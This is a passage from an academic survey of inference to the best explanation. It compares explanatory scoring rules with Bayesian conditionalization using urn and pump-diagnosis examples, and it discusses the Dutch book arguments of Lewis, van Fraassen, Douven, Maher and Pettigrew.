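Sometimes the agent knows that every hypothesis on its list is false. An engineer who fits three simple formulas to the pump's flow doesn't think any of them is exactly true, so it makes no sense to ask how probable each one is. Vassend (2019), in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, reinterprets the probabilities for such cases. The agent's credence in a hypothesis becomes how plausible it finds the claim that this hypothesis is the *best* on the list, where "best" can mean whatever the agent needs, such as having the smallest prediction error. A finite list always has a best member (Vassend sets ties aside), so a bad lot is no longer a problem, but the agent learns nothing about whether the best hypothesis is true.

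The likelihood may also be the wrong measure of fit. If the agent wants to keep its worst prediction error small, the hypothesis with the highest likelihood will often be the wrong choice. Vassend therefore allows any suitable score for how well a hypothesis does on the evidence, and asks how an agent should combine that score with its prior. He requires that neither the order nor the grouping of the scores affect the result, and that the impact of one score not depend on the impact of another. In mathematical terms, if c(x, y) is the function that combines two scores, then

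∂²c / ∂x∂y = k

for some constant k. He derives that c must be x + y if k is 0, and xy otherwise. Rescaling the results so that they sum to 1 must then use the same operation.

In the multiplicative version, inferential updating, the new credence is proportional to the score times the prior. Conditionalization is the special case where the score is the likelihood. In the additive version, predictive updating, the agent adds each score to the prior, then shifts all the totals by the same amount until they sum to 1, setting to 0 any that would end up negative. Suppose the three flow formulas have equal priors and average errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and each one's score is minus its error. The totals are 0.23, 0.13 and −0.57, and the final credences are 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The agent drops the third formula, which would only have made a weighted forecast worse. An agent looking for the truth shouldn't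 drop a hypothesis this easily, since the evidence so far may be unrepresentative. Vassend leaves it to experiment to determine whether predictive updating forecasts better in practice.

The fixed-bonus rule fails Vassend's conditions because an agent that follows it multiplies the prior by the likelihood and then adds the bonus. This fits with how its results depend on the order of the draws from the urn. Vassend accepts the rules that award bonuses in proportion to explanatory power. These rules also depend slightly on order if the agent recalculates p(E) from its latest credences after each draw. With Popper's measure and c = 0.5, the agent's credence in H1 is 0.502 after a violet ball followed by a green one, and 0.498 after the reverse order.

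### Seven scores for one pair of hypotheses

Once the agent has a list of explanations, it needs a way to decide which is best. Philosophers have proposed many formulas for this, and these can rank explanations differently even in very simple cases. Suppose H1 has a prior of 0.9 and a likelihood of 0.2 on the evidence E, while H2 has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.8. Exactly one of them is true, so p(E) is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. In the table, ¬E means that the evidence did not occur.

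| Score | Formula | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | p(H \| E) | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Likelihood | p(E \| H) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Good | ln[p(E \| H) / p(E)] | −0.26 | 1.12 |
| Popper | [p(E \| H) − p(E)] / [p(E \| H) + p(E)] | −0.13 | 0.51 |
| Schupbach–Sprenger | [p(H \| E) − p(H \| ¬E)] / [p(H \| E) + p(H \| ¬E)] | −0.17 | 0.84 |
| Crupi–Tentori | [p(E \| H) − p(E)] / [1 − p(E)] if p(E \| H) ≥ p(E); otherwise [p(E \| H) − p(E)] / p(E) | −0.23 | 0.73 |
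| Overlap coherence | p(H and E) / p(H or E) | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Only the posterior picks H1. For the same evidence, the scores of Good, Popper, Schupbach–Sprenger and Crupi–Tentori always rank hypotheses in the same order as the likelihood, so an agent that only needs to find the best explanation could use any of them. The size of the gaps between hypotheses differs from score to score, which matters when an agent uses the scores to update its credences.

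Overlap coherence, which David Glass has studied, is a compromise between the likelihood and the posterior. It is the probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true, divided by the probability that at least one of them is. A very improbable hypothesis therefore gets a low score even if it predicts the evidence well. If H2's prior falls to 0.05, overlap coherence favours H1, by 0.19 to 0.17, while the likelihood still favours H2. The posterior is more sensitive to the prior and favours H2 only when its prior is above 0.2. When H2's prior is between about 0.06 and 0.2, overlap coherence therefore ranks H2 as the better explanation even though H2 is probably false.

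With the fixed bonus, the choice of score can decide which hypothesis the agent believes. Before the bonus, the two terms are 0.18 for H1 and 0.08 for H2, so a bonus above 0.10 for H2 reverses the ranking. If the agent picks the best explanation by likelihood, a bonus of 0.15 raises the probability of H2 from 0.31 to 0.56. If it picks by posterior probability, H1 gets the bonus and the probability of H2 falls to 0.20.

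The proportional rules change the probabilities less. At c = 1, the largest weight they normally allow, H2 reaches 0.44 with Popper's score and just under 0.50 with Schupbach–Sprenger or Crupi–Tentori, so H1 stays ahead. Good's score, which has no upper limit, raises H2 to 0.56 and puts it ahead.

In *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025) needed scores that were never negative for their tests in a simulated asset market. Good's score becomes positive if one drops the logarithm. They left out the Schupbach–Sprenger and Crupi–Tentori scores because they found no standard way to convert them, and different conversions give very different results.

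These formulas use only probabilities to measure how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence, and some also include the hypothesis's prior probability. Describing a mechanism does not directly raise a hypothesis's score, so "dormitive power" can score as well as a chemical account of opium if both make sleep equally probable.

### Explanatory virtues inside Bayes' rule

People praise explanations for many things besides predicting the evidence: they are simple, they unify, they tie loose facts together. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that these virtues are parts of an ordinary Bayesian calculation. Taking the logarithm of prior times likelihood turns the product into a sum, and they split the sum into four terms:

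- descriptiveness, or how well the hypothesis predicts each fact taken alone;
- co-explanation, or how much better it predicts the facts together than it would if they were independent;
- theoretical values such as simplicity, which an agent can judge before seeing the data;
- priors that depend on the context.

The pump's two symptoms show how the first two terms work. Suppose a worn bearing makes a hot motor 75% probable and low flow 64% probable. If these were independent, both would occur 48% of the time. In fact a worn bearing produces both 60% of the time, because the two symptoms tend to come together, so the bearing's co-explanation is a factor of 0.60/0.48 = 1.25. A clog makes a hot motor 20% probable and low flow 75% probable, and produces both 15% of the time, exactly what independence predicts. The clog's factor is 1. Multiplying everything together gives

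- bearing: 0.48 × 1.25 × 0.3 = 0.180
- clog: 0.15 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.105

which are the same figures the program started with. The bearing does get credit for tying the symptoms together, and the likelihood already includes it. An agent that adds a separate bonus for co-explanation would count it twice.

Two of the theoretical values, power and unification, are expectations of the first two terms, descriptiveness and co-explanation. Power is how descriptive a hypothesis would be, on average, if it were true, and unification is how much it would co-explain, on average, if it were true. Simplicity belongs in the prior. In an experiment with invented alien diseases, people's preferences fitted descriptiveness plus a fixed penalty for elaborate explanations. Like a prior, this penalty did not depend on the data.

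The decomposition also gives a way to describe bad reasoning. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that a conspiracy theorist may overrate co-explanation relative to simplicity, favoring a theory that connects everything but needs an elaborate set of hidden causes to do so.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo's account is more convincing for the data terms than for the theoretical ones. The data terms, descriptiveness and co-explanation, follow from the definition of a likelihood, but no theorem implies that a powerful or unifying hypothesis deserves a higher prior. Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that people may treat power as either a virtue or a vice, and cite experiments in which people preferred the *less* unifying explanation. When told that Lois painted her nails in the shower, people tended to prefer "she is afraid of spilling polish on her antique rug" to "she is obsessive-compulsive", which would also predict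 many things nobody had observed. The split between descriptiveness and co-explanation also depends on the choice of variables. If doctors recorded temperature minus blood oxygen as one variable, some co-explanation would become descriptiveness, and only the sum would stay the same. A program that weighted the two terms differently could therefore change its diagnosis when the same data were recorded in different variables.

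In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this list to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the causal mechanisms inside it. They describe two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed seemingly valid but incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "virtue" for features that reliably indicate truth and call the features scientists prize "values". They add virtues from other philosophers, including whether an explanation is hard to vary without losing its fit to the data. They conclude that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification and co-explanation.

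### Whether explaining the evidence is further evidence

If the probabilities already reflect the virtues, the fact that a hypothesis explains the evidence should not raise its probability further. Roche and Sober argued in 2013 that once an agent has taken the evidence E into account, learning that a hypothesis H would explain E if both were true doesn't change H's probability. In their example, H is the hypothesis that Smith smoked, and E is the evidence that he got lung cancer. If data on cancer patients already determine how probable it is that he smoked, learning that smoking causes cancer doesn't change that probability.

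McCain and Poston accept that the probability may stay the same but argue that the evidence can still gain weight. They distinguish the weight of evidence, which is how much of it there is, from its balance, which is how probable it makes a claim. Someone who knows nothing special about an ordinary-looking die assigns a probability of 5/6 to its not landing on 1. After a million rolls, about a sixth of them 1s, the probability is still 5/6, but there is much more evidence for it. Similarly, if statistics show that smoking causes cancer and scientists then discover how it does so, the claim is no more probable than before but has more support. If part of the data turned out to be fabricated, knowing the mechanism would keep the claim's probability high.

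A critic can say that the million rolls do change the probability that the die is fair. McCain and Poston reply with a case in which several trustworthy witnesses say the same thing. Further witnesses add support, although the credence was already close to 1. This reply is weaker than they suggest, because a credence close to 1 can still increase slightly.

The weight of evidence behind an estimate clearly matters, and conditionalization can represent it. Suppose one program estimates a cancer rate of 0.6 from ten patients and another gets the same estimate from a thousand. If the next five patients are all healthy, the first program's observed rate drops to 0.40 and the second's to 0.597. A mechanism could also make an estimate harder to change, as the extra patients do. But this is a reason to change the credence less when new evidence comes in, whereas the explanationist bonus changes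 it now.

Nevin Climenhaga answers Roche and Sober more directly. He argues that H is often more probable given E and an explanatory connection between H and E than given E and no such connection. The two sides are partly discussing different situations. Roche and Sober's example supplies the relevant frequency, and if that frequency applies to Smith, the mechanism adds nothing. Suppose instead that a technician has records linking worn bearings to hot motors in an old model of pump, and the pump in front of her is new. She can expect the link to hold in the new pump if it exists because friction heats the motor, but not if it exists only because old pumps tend to have both problems. Once she knows what explains the link, she knows which likelihood to use and can conditionalize.

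### One ball, two best explanations

The worked examples so far have compared hypotheses on a single list. Climenhaga (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent*, gives an example in which an agent asks two questions about the same evidence. Four urns each hold four balls, all black or white. U1 has no black balls, U2 has two, U3 has three and U4 has four. Somebody tosses a coin. If it lands heads, a second toss chooses between U1 and U4. If it lands tails, the second toss chooses between U2 and U3. You then draw a black ball from the chosen urn.

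When the question is which urn was used, U4 is the best explanation of the black ball, since it made a black ball certain and all four urns were equally probable. When the question is how the first toss landed, tails is the better explanation, since it made a black ball 5/8 probable and heads only 1/2. But U4 comes up only after heads, so an agent that believes the best answer to each question contradicts itself after seeing a single ball.

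Credences with a bonus don't fare better. Climenhaga sets the bonus at 1/8 and applies it to each question.

| | Conditionalization | Bonus of 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 4/9 | 4/11 |
| Tails | 5/9 | 7/11 |
| U4 | 4/9 | 6/11 |
| U3 | 3/9 | 3/11 |
| U2 | 2/9 | 2/11 |

The black ball has ruled out U1, so "heads" and "U4" are now true in exactly the same circumstances. Conditionalization assigns both a probability of 4/9. The agent with the bonus assigns 4/11 to one and 6/11 to the other, so its credences at that moment break the rules of probability, regardless of how they change over time. The proportional rules have the same fault whenever c is above 0.

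The milder norm of being more confident in better explanations is safe as long as the agent ranks each list separately, as the conditionalization column shows. The norm fails if the agent ranks everything together by likelihood, because the agent would then have to be more confident in U4 than in tails and more confident in tails than in heads, even though heads and U4 must have the same probability.

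An agent might try to avoid contradictions by believing only explanations that are more probable than not. U4, at 4/9, would fail this test. Climenhaga has a second case for that rule. A jury considers four equally probable stories about the death of Mr Boddy:

- Plum killed him in self-defence, without planning it, with the revolver;
- Plum killed him for money, having planned it, with the revolver;
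- Green killed him in self-defence, having planned it, with the revolver;
- Green killed him for money, without planning it, with another weapon.

The jury then learns that the weapon was the revolver, which leaves the first three stories. Plum is the killer in two of them, self-defence is the motive in two, and the killing was planned in two. Each of these claims has a probability of 2/3 and explains the revolver better than its rival, but no story contains all three. Climenhaga can build such a case for any threshold short of certainty by adding more questions. Some philosophers already accept that large sets of reasonable beliefs can be inconsistent, and they could accept this one too. Believing two claims that contradict each other, as in the urn case, is much harder to defend.

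Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers tried to rule out incoherence by assuming that when A and B can't both be true, the bonus for "A or B" equals the bonus for A plus the bonus for B. The urn example violates this assumption, because heads is equivalent to "U1 or U4" and gets no bonus, while U4 gets one. De Pretis and colleagues note that the scores in the earlier table don't generally add up this way either.

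The most promising repair is to award the bonus only to complete stories, such as "heads and U4", and to calculate the credence of anything else by adding up the credences of the stories it covers. Heads and U4 then each get 6/11, and the credences are coherent. Climenhaga objects that real reasoners can't formulate complete stories, and that this repair ignores how well tails explains the ball. How serious the first objection is depends on the agent. A program that considers only four urns, or two pump faults, can easily list every complete story, but with twenty possible faults, each present or absent, it would need more than a million. The second objection applies even to the small program, which now gives heads the larger credence although tails is the better explanation of a black ball.

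Avoiding questions whose best answers contradict each other does not solve the problem either. Climenhaga changes the tosses so that U4 has a 1% chance of coming up after tails, which makes "tails" and "U4" compatible. The agent's credence in heads is then 0.37 if it calculates it directly, with a bonus of 1/8, but 0.46 if it adds up its credences in the stories that include heads.

Conditionalization avoids all this because it preserves the relations among the agent's earlier credences. But Climenhaga doesn't recommend it as a universal rule, since an agent that starts with irrational credences will carry them forward. He thinks an agent should base its credences on the objective probability of each hypothesis given the agent's total evidence, with explanation helping to set the priors, as Weisberg proposed.

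### Saying more and being less probable

Van Fraassen had argued earlier against treating explanatory quality as a sign of truth. Good explanations tend to be informative, but a theory that contains all of another theory's claims and more can't be the more probable of the two. A feature gives a reason to believe a theory only if it makes the theory more likely to be true, so he concluded that the features that make a theory informative give no reason to believe it.

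McCain and Poston reply that the same reasoning would forbid almost any new belief. It is reasonable to believe that a card drawn at random is not the king of hearts, since the probability is 0.98. Yet adding this or any other uncertain belief makes it less likely that all of one's beliefs are true. They also point out that scientists usually replace a theory rather than extend it. Newton's laws replaced Kepler's second law, for example, so the comparison between a theory and a longer version of itself doesn't apply.

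When the theories are real rivals, conditionalization can favour the better explanation, as it did with the pump. In McCain and Poston's example, two facts raise the probability of the better explanation from 0.3 to 0.79 without any bonus. Believing that explanation is still riskier than believing the two facts alone, but the agent was choosing between rival explanations.

Mckay, in *Explanatory virtues and reasons for belief*, adds that van Fraassen's argument would imply that no theory gains support from fitting the data, and that it wrongly treats a theory and a part of that theory as competing explanations. A list of candidate explanations can contain the same mistake. "The bearing is worn and the shaft is bent" may make the pump's symptoms more probable than "the bearing is worn" does. A program that scores by likelihood would then rank the longer hypothesis first, even though it can't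 be more probable than the shorter one. Listing "worn bearing, bent shaft" and "worn bearing, straight shaft" as rivals avoids this, because neither is part of the other.

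## Betting against an agent that favours the best explanation

After seeing one black ball, the agent in Climenhaga's urn example gives heads a credence of 4/11 and U4 a credence of 6/11, although the two are now true in the same circumstances. Anyone who notices this can buy from the agent, for $4, a ticket that pays $11 if the coin landed heads, and sell the agent, for $6, a ticket that pays $11 if the urn was U4. Both prices are fair by the agent's own credences. Either both tickets pay or neither does, so the payouts cancel out and the agent loses $2.

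Bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one, but that together lose it money whatever happens, form a Dutch book. This one is synchronic, because it exploits credences that the agent holds at a single time. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such books to argue that credences should obey the probability axioms. Their argument assumes a link between credence and betting: an agent whose credence in a claim is p should be willing to buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. (At exactly p dollars the agent is indifferent, so an exploiter may have to add a fraction of a cent to each offer. The sums below leave that out.)

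An agent can avoid the synchronic book by giving the bonus only to complete stories. When the only question is which of two urns it has, every hypothesis is a complete story, and the agent's credences are coherent both before and after it sees a ball. But the bonus makes the agent pay more for a bet after the draw than it charged for the same bet before, which makes a diachronic Dutch book possible. David Lewis devised this argument and presented it in a Princeton seminar in the 1970s. Paul Teller reported it in print in 1973, and Lewis himself published it only in 1999.

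### Losing a dollar on one draw

Pettigrew's urn again holds either mostly violet balls (H1) or mostly green ones (H2), and the better explanation gets a bonus of c = 0.5. After one draw, the agent's credence in the better explanation is 5/6, whereas conditionalization would give 2/3.

Before the draw, the exploiter buys two tickets from the agent for $4 each:

- One pays $6 if H1 is true. It lapses, and the agent refunds the $4, unless the ball is violet.
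- The other pays $6 if H2 is true. It lapses, and the agent refunds the $4, unless the ball is green.

The agent should find $4 a fair price for the H1 ticket, because its ordinary priors imply a credence of 2/3 in H1 given a violet ball. The ticket is worth the same as two simpler tickets together: one that pays $6 if the ball is violet and H1 is true, and one that pays $4 if the ball is green. The agent values each at $2.

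If the ball is violet, the H2 ticket lapses and the agent refunds its price. The agent's credence in H1 is now 5/6, so it will pay $5 to buy back the H1 ticket it sold for $4, losing $1. Nobody needs to look inside the urn to settle the bets. If the ball is green, the same thing happens with the H2 ticket.

The loss is a sixth of the stake. For any bonus c, it is

(2 + 6c) / (3 + 6c) − 2/3 = 2c / (3 + 6c)

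per dollar staked, which is about three cents at c = 0.05 and approaches a third of a dollar as c grows. At c = 0 the agent buys the ticket back for what it charged and loses nothing.

Lewis's theorem, which Pettigrew states in general form, applies to any update rule that departs from conditionalization, whether or not the rule favours explanations. An agent with such a rule will accept certain bets before the evidence arrives and, whatever the evidence turns out to be, further bets afterwards that guarantee an overall loss. An agent that was too cautious, and moved only to 0.6 after a violet ball, would lose in the same way once the exploiter reversed the trades.

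### Bayesian Peter and the Preacher

In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen used Lewis's argument to attack inference to the best explanation, with a story about a die of unknown bias. Peter, a Bayesian, gives equal priors to ten hypotheses, on which the probability of an ace is 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. If the first four tosses are all aces, conditionalization raises the probability that the die always lands ace from 10% to 39.5%, and gives another ace a probability of 87%.

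A travelling Preacher persuades Peter that hypotheses which explain the run deserve extra credence. With the Preacher's rule, Peter will give a fifth ace a probability of 0.9 after four aces. Van Fraassen leaves the details of the rule open, but a bonus of about 0.07 for "always ace" would have this effect if Peter updated on all four tosses at once. Before the first toss, a friend sells Peter three bets at prices that both consider fair:

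| Bet | What it pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| I | $10,000 if the first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not | $325.05 |
| II | $1,300 if the first four tosses are not all aces | $970.67 |
| III | $300 if the first four tosses are all aces | $76.00 |

Peter pays $1,371.72. If the run of aces fails, he collects $1,300 from Bet II. If it succeeds, he collects $300 from Bet III, and Bet I now pays $10,000 if the next toss isn't an ace. Peter gives that a probability of 0.1, so he sells the bet back to his friend for $1,000. Either way he receives $1,300, for a net loss of $71.72.

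Bet I is mainly responsible for Peter's loss. Suppose he had instead bought a bet against a fifth ace that would be called off unless the first four tosses were aces. He would have paid about $1,283 for it and sold it for $1,000, losing $283, but only if the run occurred, which had a probability of about a quarter. Bets II and III turn this possible loss into a certain loss about a quarter of the size. The urn example needs no such side bets because the agent overshoots after either colour.

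The pump program would lose in the same way as Peter. It overshoots, giving a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.63, on symptoms that had a prior probability of 0.285. With side bets on whether the symptoms appear, an exploiter could take about 3.4 cents per dollar staked, whatever the pump did.

Van Fraassen stresses that Peter could have worked out beforehand, from his own probabilities, that he was certain to lose money if he traded at prices he considered fair and then followed the Preacher's rule. Van Fraassen concludes that anyone who adopts any probabilistic rule of inference to the best explanation becomes incoherent.

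### What the exploiter needs to know

The exploiter needs no more information about the die or the urn than the agent has, but he must know the agent's update rule well enough to predict which way its credence will depart from the Bayesian one. Sobel (1990), in *Conditional Probabilities, Conditionalization, and Dutch Books*, therefore discusses books against "known non-conditionalizers".

Suppose the exploiter knows only that, after a violet ball, the agent is equally likely to settle on 5/6 or 1/2. He buys the H1 ticket for $4 as before. If the agent settles on 5/6, he sells the ticket back for $5. If it settles on 1/2, he can keep the ticket, which is worth $4 on average if a fair coin decided the urn's contents. He can therefore expect to profit over many such deals, but he might lose his $4 on any one of them, so this is no longer a Dutch book.

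Van Fraassen used this condition to defend a freer way of changing one's mind. Lewis had claimed that a rational person who considers the possible courses of experience will know, practical limits aside, what they would believe at the end of each. Van Fraassen saw no reason to accept this. Someone might wait until the evidence is in to decide what to think, expecting to decide sensibly. They may then adopt a bold new hypothesis, and nobody can prepare a book against them because not even they knew which credences they would adopt. Van Fraassen holds that rationality permits whatever it does not forbid, and compares this to the English conception of law. His argument is against following inference to the best explanation *as a rule*, and he doesn't think that rationality requires conditionalization either.

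This exemption does little to protect most programs. A deterministic program follows a rule even if its engineers never stated it as a policy, and anyone with a copy can find its future credences by running it on each possible input. An outsider without a copy could estimate them by watching enough updates. Adding randomness would make the program harder to exploit with certainty, but it would still lose money on average because of its average overshoot.

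The exploiter must also know what the agent might learn. If the urn could contain a red ball and the agent drew it, both tickets would lapse and nobody would lose money. The exploiter can even lose money if the agent has private evidence. Suppose the agent draws a violet ball and then glimpses another ball in the urn, which is green. The two observations together are equally probable under H1 and H2, so the agent's credence in H1 is 1/2, with or without a bonus. It will pay at most $3 for the ticket that the exploiter bought for $4.

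Finally, the agent has to bet at its stated credences. A cautious trader sells a ticket for a little more than it is worth to it and buys for a little less. In the urn example at c = 0.5, a margin of a twelfth of the stake on each side removes the loss, since the agent would then sell and buy back at $4.50. At c = 0.05, a margin of about one and a half cents per dollar is enough. A program can also report a credence of 5/6 without being authorised to trade on it. The pump program only orders inspections and parts, so for now its losses are hypothetical.

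### Choosing a prior that gives the same answers

Van Fraassen's Preacher has an answer to the charge of incoherence. When Peter first has doubts, the Preacher tells him that he should have changed his conditional probabilities in advance to match what he knew he would believe after four aces. Peter agrees but still prices the three bets by his old probabilities. If he had kept his probability of about 0.25 for the run of aces and set the probability of a miss after it at 0.1, he would have priced Bet I at $253.33. The three bets would then have cost him exactly $1,300, and he would have broken even.

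In 1999 Douven developed a general version of this defence, which Pettigrew sets out and criticizes. The agent works out the posteriors that the explanationist rule would give it after each possible piece of evidence. It then picks any probabilities it likes for the pieces of evidence, as long as none is 0 or 1 and they add up to 1, and sets its new prior q by

q(H and E) = (explanationist posterior of H after E) × q(E).

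For the urn at c = 0.5, with violet and green equally probable, the new prior is:

| | Violet | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| H2 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/2 |

If the agent conditionalizes on a violet ball, its credence in H1 becomes (5/12)/(1/2) = 5/6, the posterior it wanted. Lewis's Dutch book fails because the agent now asks $5 for each conditional ticket at the start.

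Pettigrew points out that this prior violates the Principal Principle, since it gives violet a probability of 5/6 under H1 instead of 2/3. Choosing other probabilities for the two colours doesn't help. To give violet a probability of 2/3 under H1, the agent would have to set the overall probability of violet at 2/7, and to give green a probability of 2/3 under H2, it would have to set the overall probability of green at 2/7 too. But every ball is one colour or the other, so the two overall probabilities must add up to 1, and these add up to only 4/7. Pettigrew proves that the urn has the same problem for any c above 0.

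An agent with this prior is safe from a sure loss, but it still makes bad bets. A ticket that pays $6 if the ball drawn has the urn's majority colour is worth $4, because the chance of drawing that colour is 2/3 whichever urn it is. The agent's prior puts the probability at 5/12 + 5/12, or 5/6, so the agent would pay $5. It may win on any particular draw, but over many draws it loses an average of $1 a ticket, the same amount it was certain to lose to Lewis's book.

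Douven anticipated that such a prior might be open to a betting argument, and replied that an agent could see the loss coming and refuse the last bet. Pettigrew answers that the agent would have no reason to refuse, because by its own credences each bet in the argument for the Principal Principle is worth accepting, even given the bets it has already made. The majority-colour ticket involves only one bet, at a price the agent thinks is fair. The agent can't see the loss coming unless it consults the chances, which differ from its prior.

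To avoid a sure loss, the agent must also hold the unusual prior from the beginning. If it started with the ordinary prior and switched before the draw to escape Lewis's book, an exploiter could buy the majority-colour ticket from it for $4 before the switch and sell the ticket back for $5 afterwards. The agent would be certain to lose $1 without having learned anything.

The Principal Principle applies only where the agent knows the chances. An engineer could use Douven's construction for a new model of pump with no failure records without contradicting any known frequency. The resulting program would be an ordinary Bayesian one that assigns a higher probability than another engineer might to evidence that closely fits the hypotheses. This defence therefore keeps the explanationist's posteriors but abandons the explanationist rule.

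Reproducing the agent's credences by conditionalization can also require odd priors. Under Douven's procedure, which updates the latest credences after each draw, the result depends on the order of the draws. A prior that reproduced this would have to treat the order as evidence about what is in the urn.

### Looking ahead before betting

Lewis's argument depends on the agent accepting the first trades. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, argues that an agent who foresees the later trades would refuse the first ones. His main example concerns a person who may get drunk.

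Suppose you are certain that you can't drive safely after ten drinks, but you know that after drinking them you would be certain that you could. There is a 50% chance that you will have the ten drinks tonight. A bookie offers you a bet: you win 2 if you get drunk and can't drive safely, lose 2 if you get drunk and can, and lose 1 if you stay sober. By your present credences, its expected value is 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, so you accept. If you get drunk, he offers a second bet, on which you win 1 if you can drive safely and lose 3 if you can't. You accept that too, because by then you are certain that you can. Whatever happens, you lose 1 overall.

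If being open to such a book were irrational, you would have to trust your drunken judgment now, as a principle called Reflection requires. Reflection is the principle that, on the supposition that you will later have a certain credence in something, you should have that credence in it now. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, recounts that van Fraassen used diachronic books to argue for Reflection as well as conditionalization, and that some philosophers replied that, since Reflection is implausible, diachronic Dutch book arguments in general must be flawed.

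Maher argues that you wouldn't accept the first bet. You can foresee that if you take it and get drunk, you will take the second bet too, so the first bet amounts to a certain loss of 1. He compares the second bet to a tax. Someone who thinks rain is 50% probable can reasonably refuse an even bet on rain if she will owe tax on her winnings and can't deduct her losses. Her refusal doesn't show that her credence in rain is below 50%, because the bet isn't even after tax.

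The agent with the urn can avoid a loss by the same reasoning. It knows that if it sells the tickets for $4 each, it will later buy one back for $5, so it declines to sell. Maher says that Lewis's argument fails for the same reason as the argument for Reflection.

One might repair the argument by making the agent uncertain whether the second offer will come. Suppose the exploiter pays $4.10 for each ticket. If he never returns, the agent makes an expected profit of ten cents, since only one ticket stays live. If he does return, it loses ninety cents. The agent should sell if it thinks the probability of his returning is below 10%. It may then lose money, but it took a reasonable risk, and the loss was never certain by its own credences. The exploiter could still choose to inflict the loss, but Maher replies that going for a walk isn't irrational just because your neighbour could shoot you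 as you pass his house.

Another way to repair the Dutch book argument is to claim that rational agents never expect to make choices they now consider mistaken. Maher rejects this claim because people can foresee being drugged against their will, and because it amounts to Reflection, the principle the argument was meant to prove.

Several writers have used look-ahead to defend other update rules. Douven argues that an update rule should be assessed together with the agent's decision principles, such as Maher's. According to Douven, his own 1999 paper, a 2004 paper by Tregear, and Eberhardt and Danks's *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences* describe combinations that let an agent depart from conditionalization without being open to a diachronic book. The exploiter therefore needs both to know the agent's update rule and to face an agent that considers each bet as it comes, without looking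 ahead.

Look-ahead makes the agent miss some good opportunities. If the exploiter offered $4.50 for each ticket, a conditionalizer would sell, refuse to buy the live one back for $5, and keep an expected profit of fifty cents. The explanationist agent knows it will buy the ticket back, so it has to turn down a good price to protect itself from its own later decision.

Looking ahead protects the agent's money but gives no support to the bonus. The agent also has to take a strange view of its update rule. Before the draw, it refuses to sell because it considers $5 too much to pay for the H1 ticket after a violet ball, which means it considers 5/6 too high a credence to have at that point. The drinker can disown her drunken judgment, but someone who defends the bonus is supposed to think that 5/6 is right. If the agent thinks so, it should ask $5 for the conditional ticket from the start, but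 then it has adopted Douven's alternative prior, which conflicts with the known chances.

### Whether the agent should mind

Maher describes a case in which someone should accept a faulty update. You can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. On your own, you wouldn't bet. You think there is a 90% chance that a man called Persi knows how the coin will land, but you also know that if you talk to him, you will become completely certain of whatever he says, which is more confidence than conditionalization allows. You should still talk to him, because doing so has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or 70 cents.

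The example is a fair model of choosing a machine. A diagnostic program that is overconfident in its best explanation may be much better than no program if it is the only one that reads the sensors. But the example doesn't show that the overconfidence is useful. If you could hear Persi's answer and become only 90% confident, you would make the same bet, with the same expected gain of 70 cents, and be better placed to refuse a worse bet later. Maher holds that conditionalization is not a universal requirement of rationality, but that when other things are equal, an agent can always do at least as well without violating it.

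Douven goes further and argues that the departure itself may bring benefits that outweigh the risk of a sure loss, such as reaching the truth sooner. According to Pettigrew's blog post *Accuracy and explanation* (2020), Douven considers exposure to a Dutch book a practical fault rather than an epistemic one, and not a pressing problem, since few people ever meet a bookie who would exploit it. Pettigrew concedes that this criticism of the Dutch book argument "hits the mark".

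Defenders of Dutch book arguments often say that the sure loss matters only because it reveals an inconsistency. This is plausible for synchronic books. Brian Skyrms argued that an agent open to such a book values the same bet differently under different descriptions, as Climenhaga's agent does with heads and U4. Douven replies that the point doesn't extend to diachronic books, because people who pay different prices at different times may simply have changed their minds.

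That reply is right about van Fraassen's uncommitted reasoner, but less convincing for an agent with a fixed rule. The $4 price was for a ticket that counts only if the ball is violet, so it already allowed for everything the agent would learn from a violet ball. The agent has no evidence beyond that when it later pays $5. If it knows its own rule, it can also see before the draw that it is selling the ticket for $4 while planning to pay $5 for it. This is a milder fault than Climenhaga's agent has, because the agent's credences at that time are still coherent, but it is hard to call it a change of mind when the agent holds the price and the plan at the same time.

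In *Against Conditionalization* (1990), Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos objected more broadly, denying that betting arguments establish conditionalization as a requirement of rationality. They argued that having a credence doesn't oblige anyone to bet, and that an agent capable of ordinary deduction can refuse a set of bets once it works out that the set must lose. Pettigrew similarly observes that if Douven's advice to refuse the last bet were a good enough answer, it would also rescue agents whose credences break the probability axioms. That is awkward for Douven if he wants to keep the axioms, though less so for someone who doubts the link between credence and betting from the start.

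Their doubt seems stronger for programs than for people. Philosophers who define credences by betting behaviour can't easily separate the two, but an engineer can, because the pump program's 0.75 is a number in a table, and whether the program ever trades at that number is a separate design decision. Deduction alone won't protect a program that does trade. Before the draw it has been offered only half of the exploiter's bets, so to work out that the full set loses, it must also predict the later offers and its own response to them, as Maher's agent does.

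How much the exposure matters depends on where the program works. A diagnostic program in a pump room will probably never meet anyone trying to exploit it. A trading program that posts prices, takes large stakes and runs the same code in many copies could lose three cents on the dollar repeatedly, even with a bonus as small as 0.05. Pettigrew agrees with Douven that exposure to a sure loss doesn't by itself make an agent irrational. But he doubts that any benefit can make up for it, because other theorems concern how well an agent should expect its update rule to serve it in ordinary decisions, where nobody is trying to cheat it.

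## Proofs that conditionalization is expected to do best

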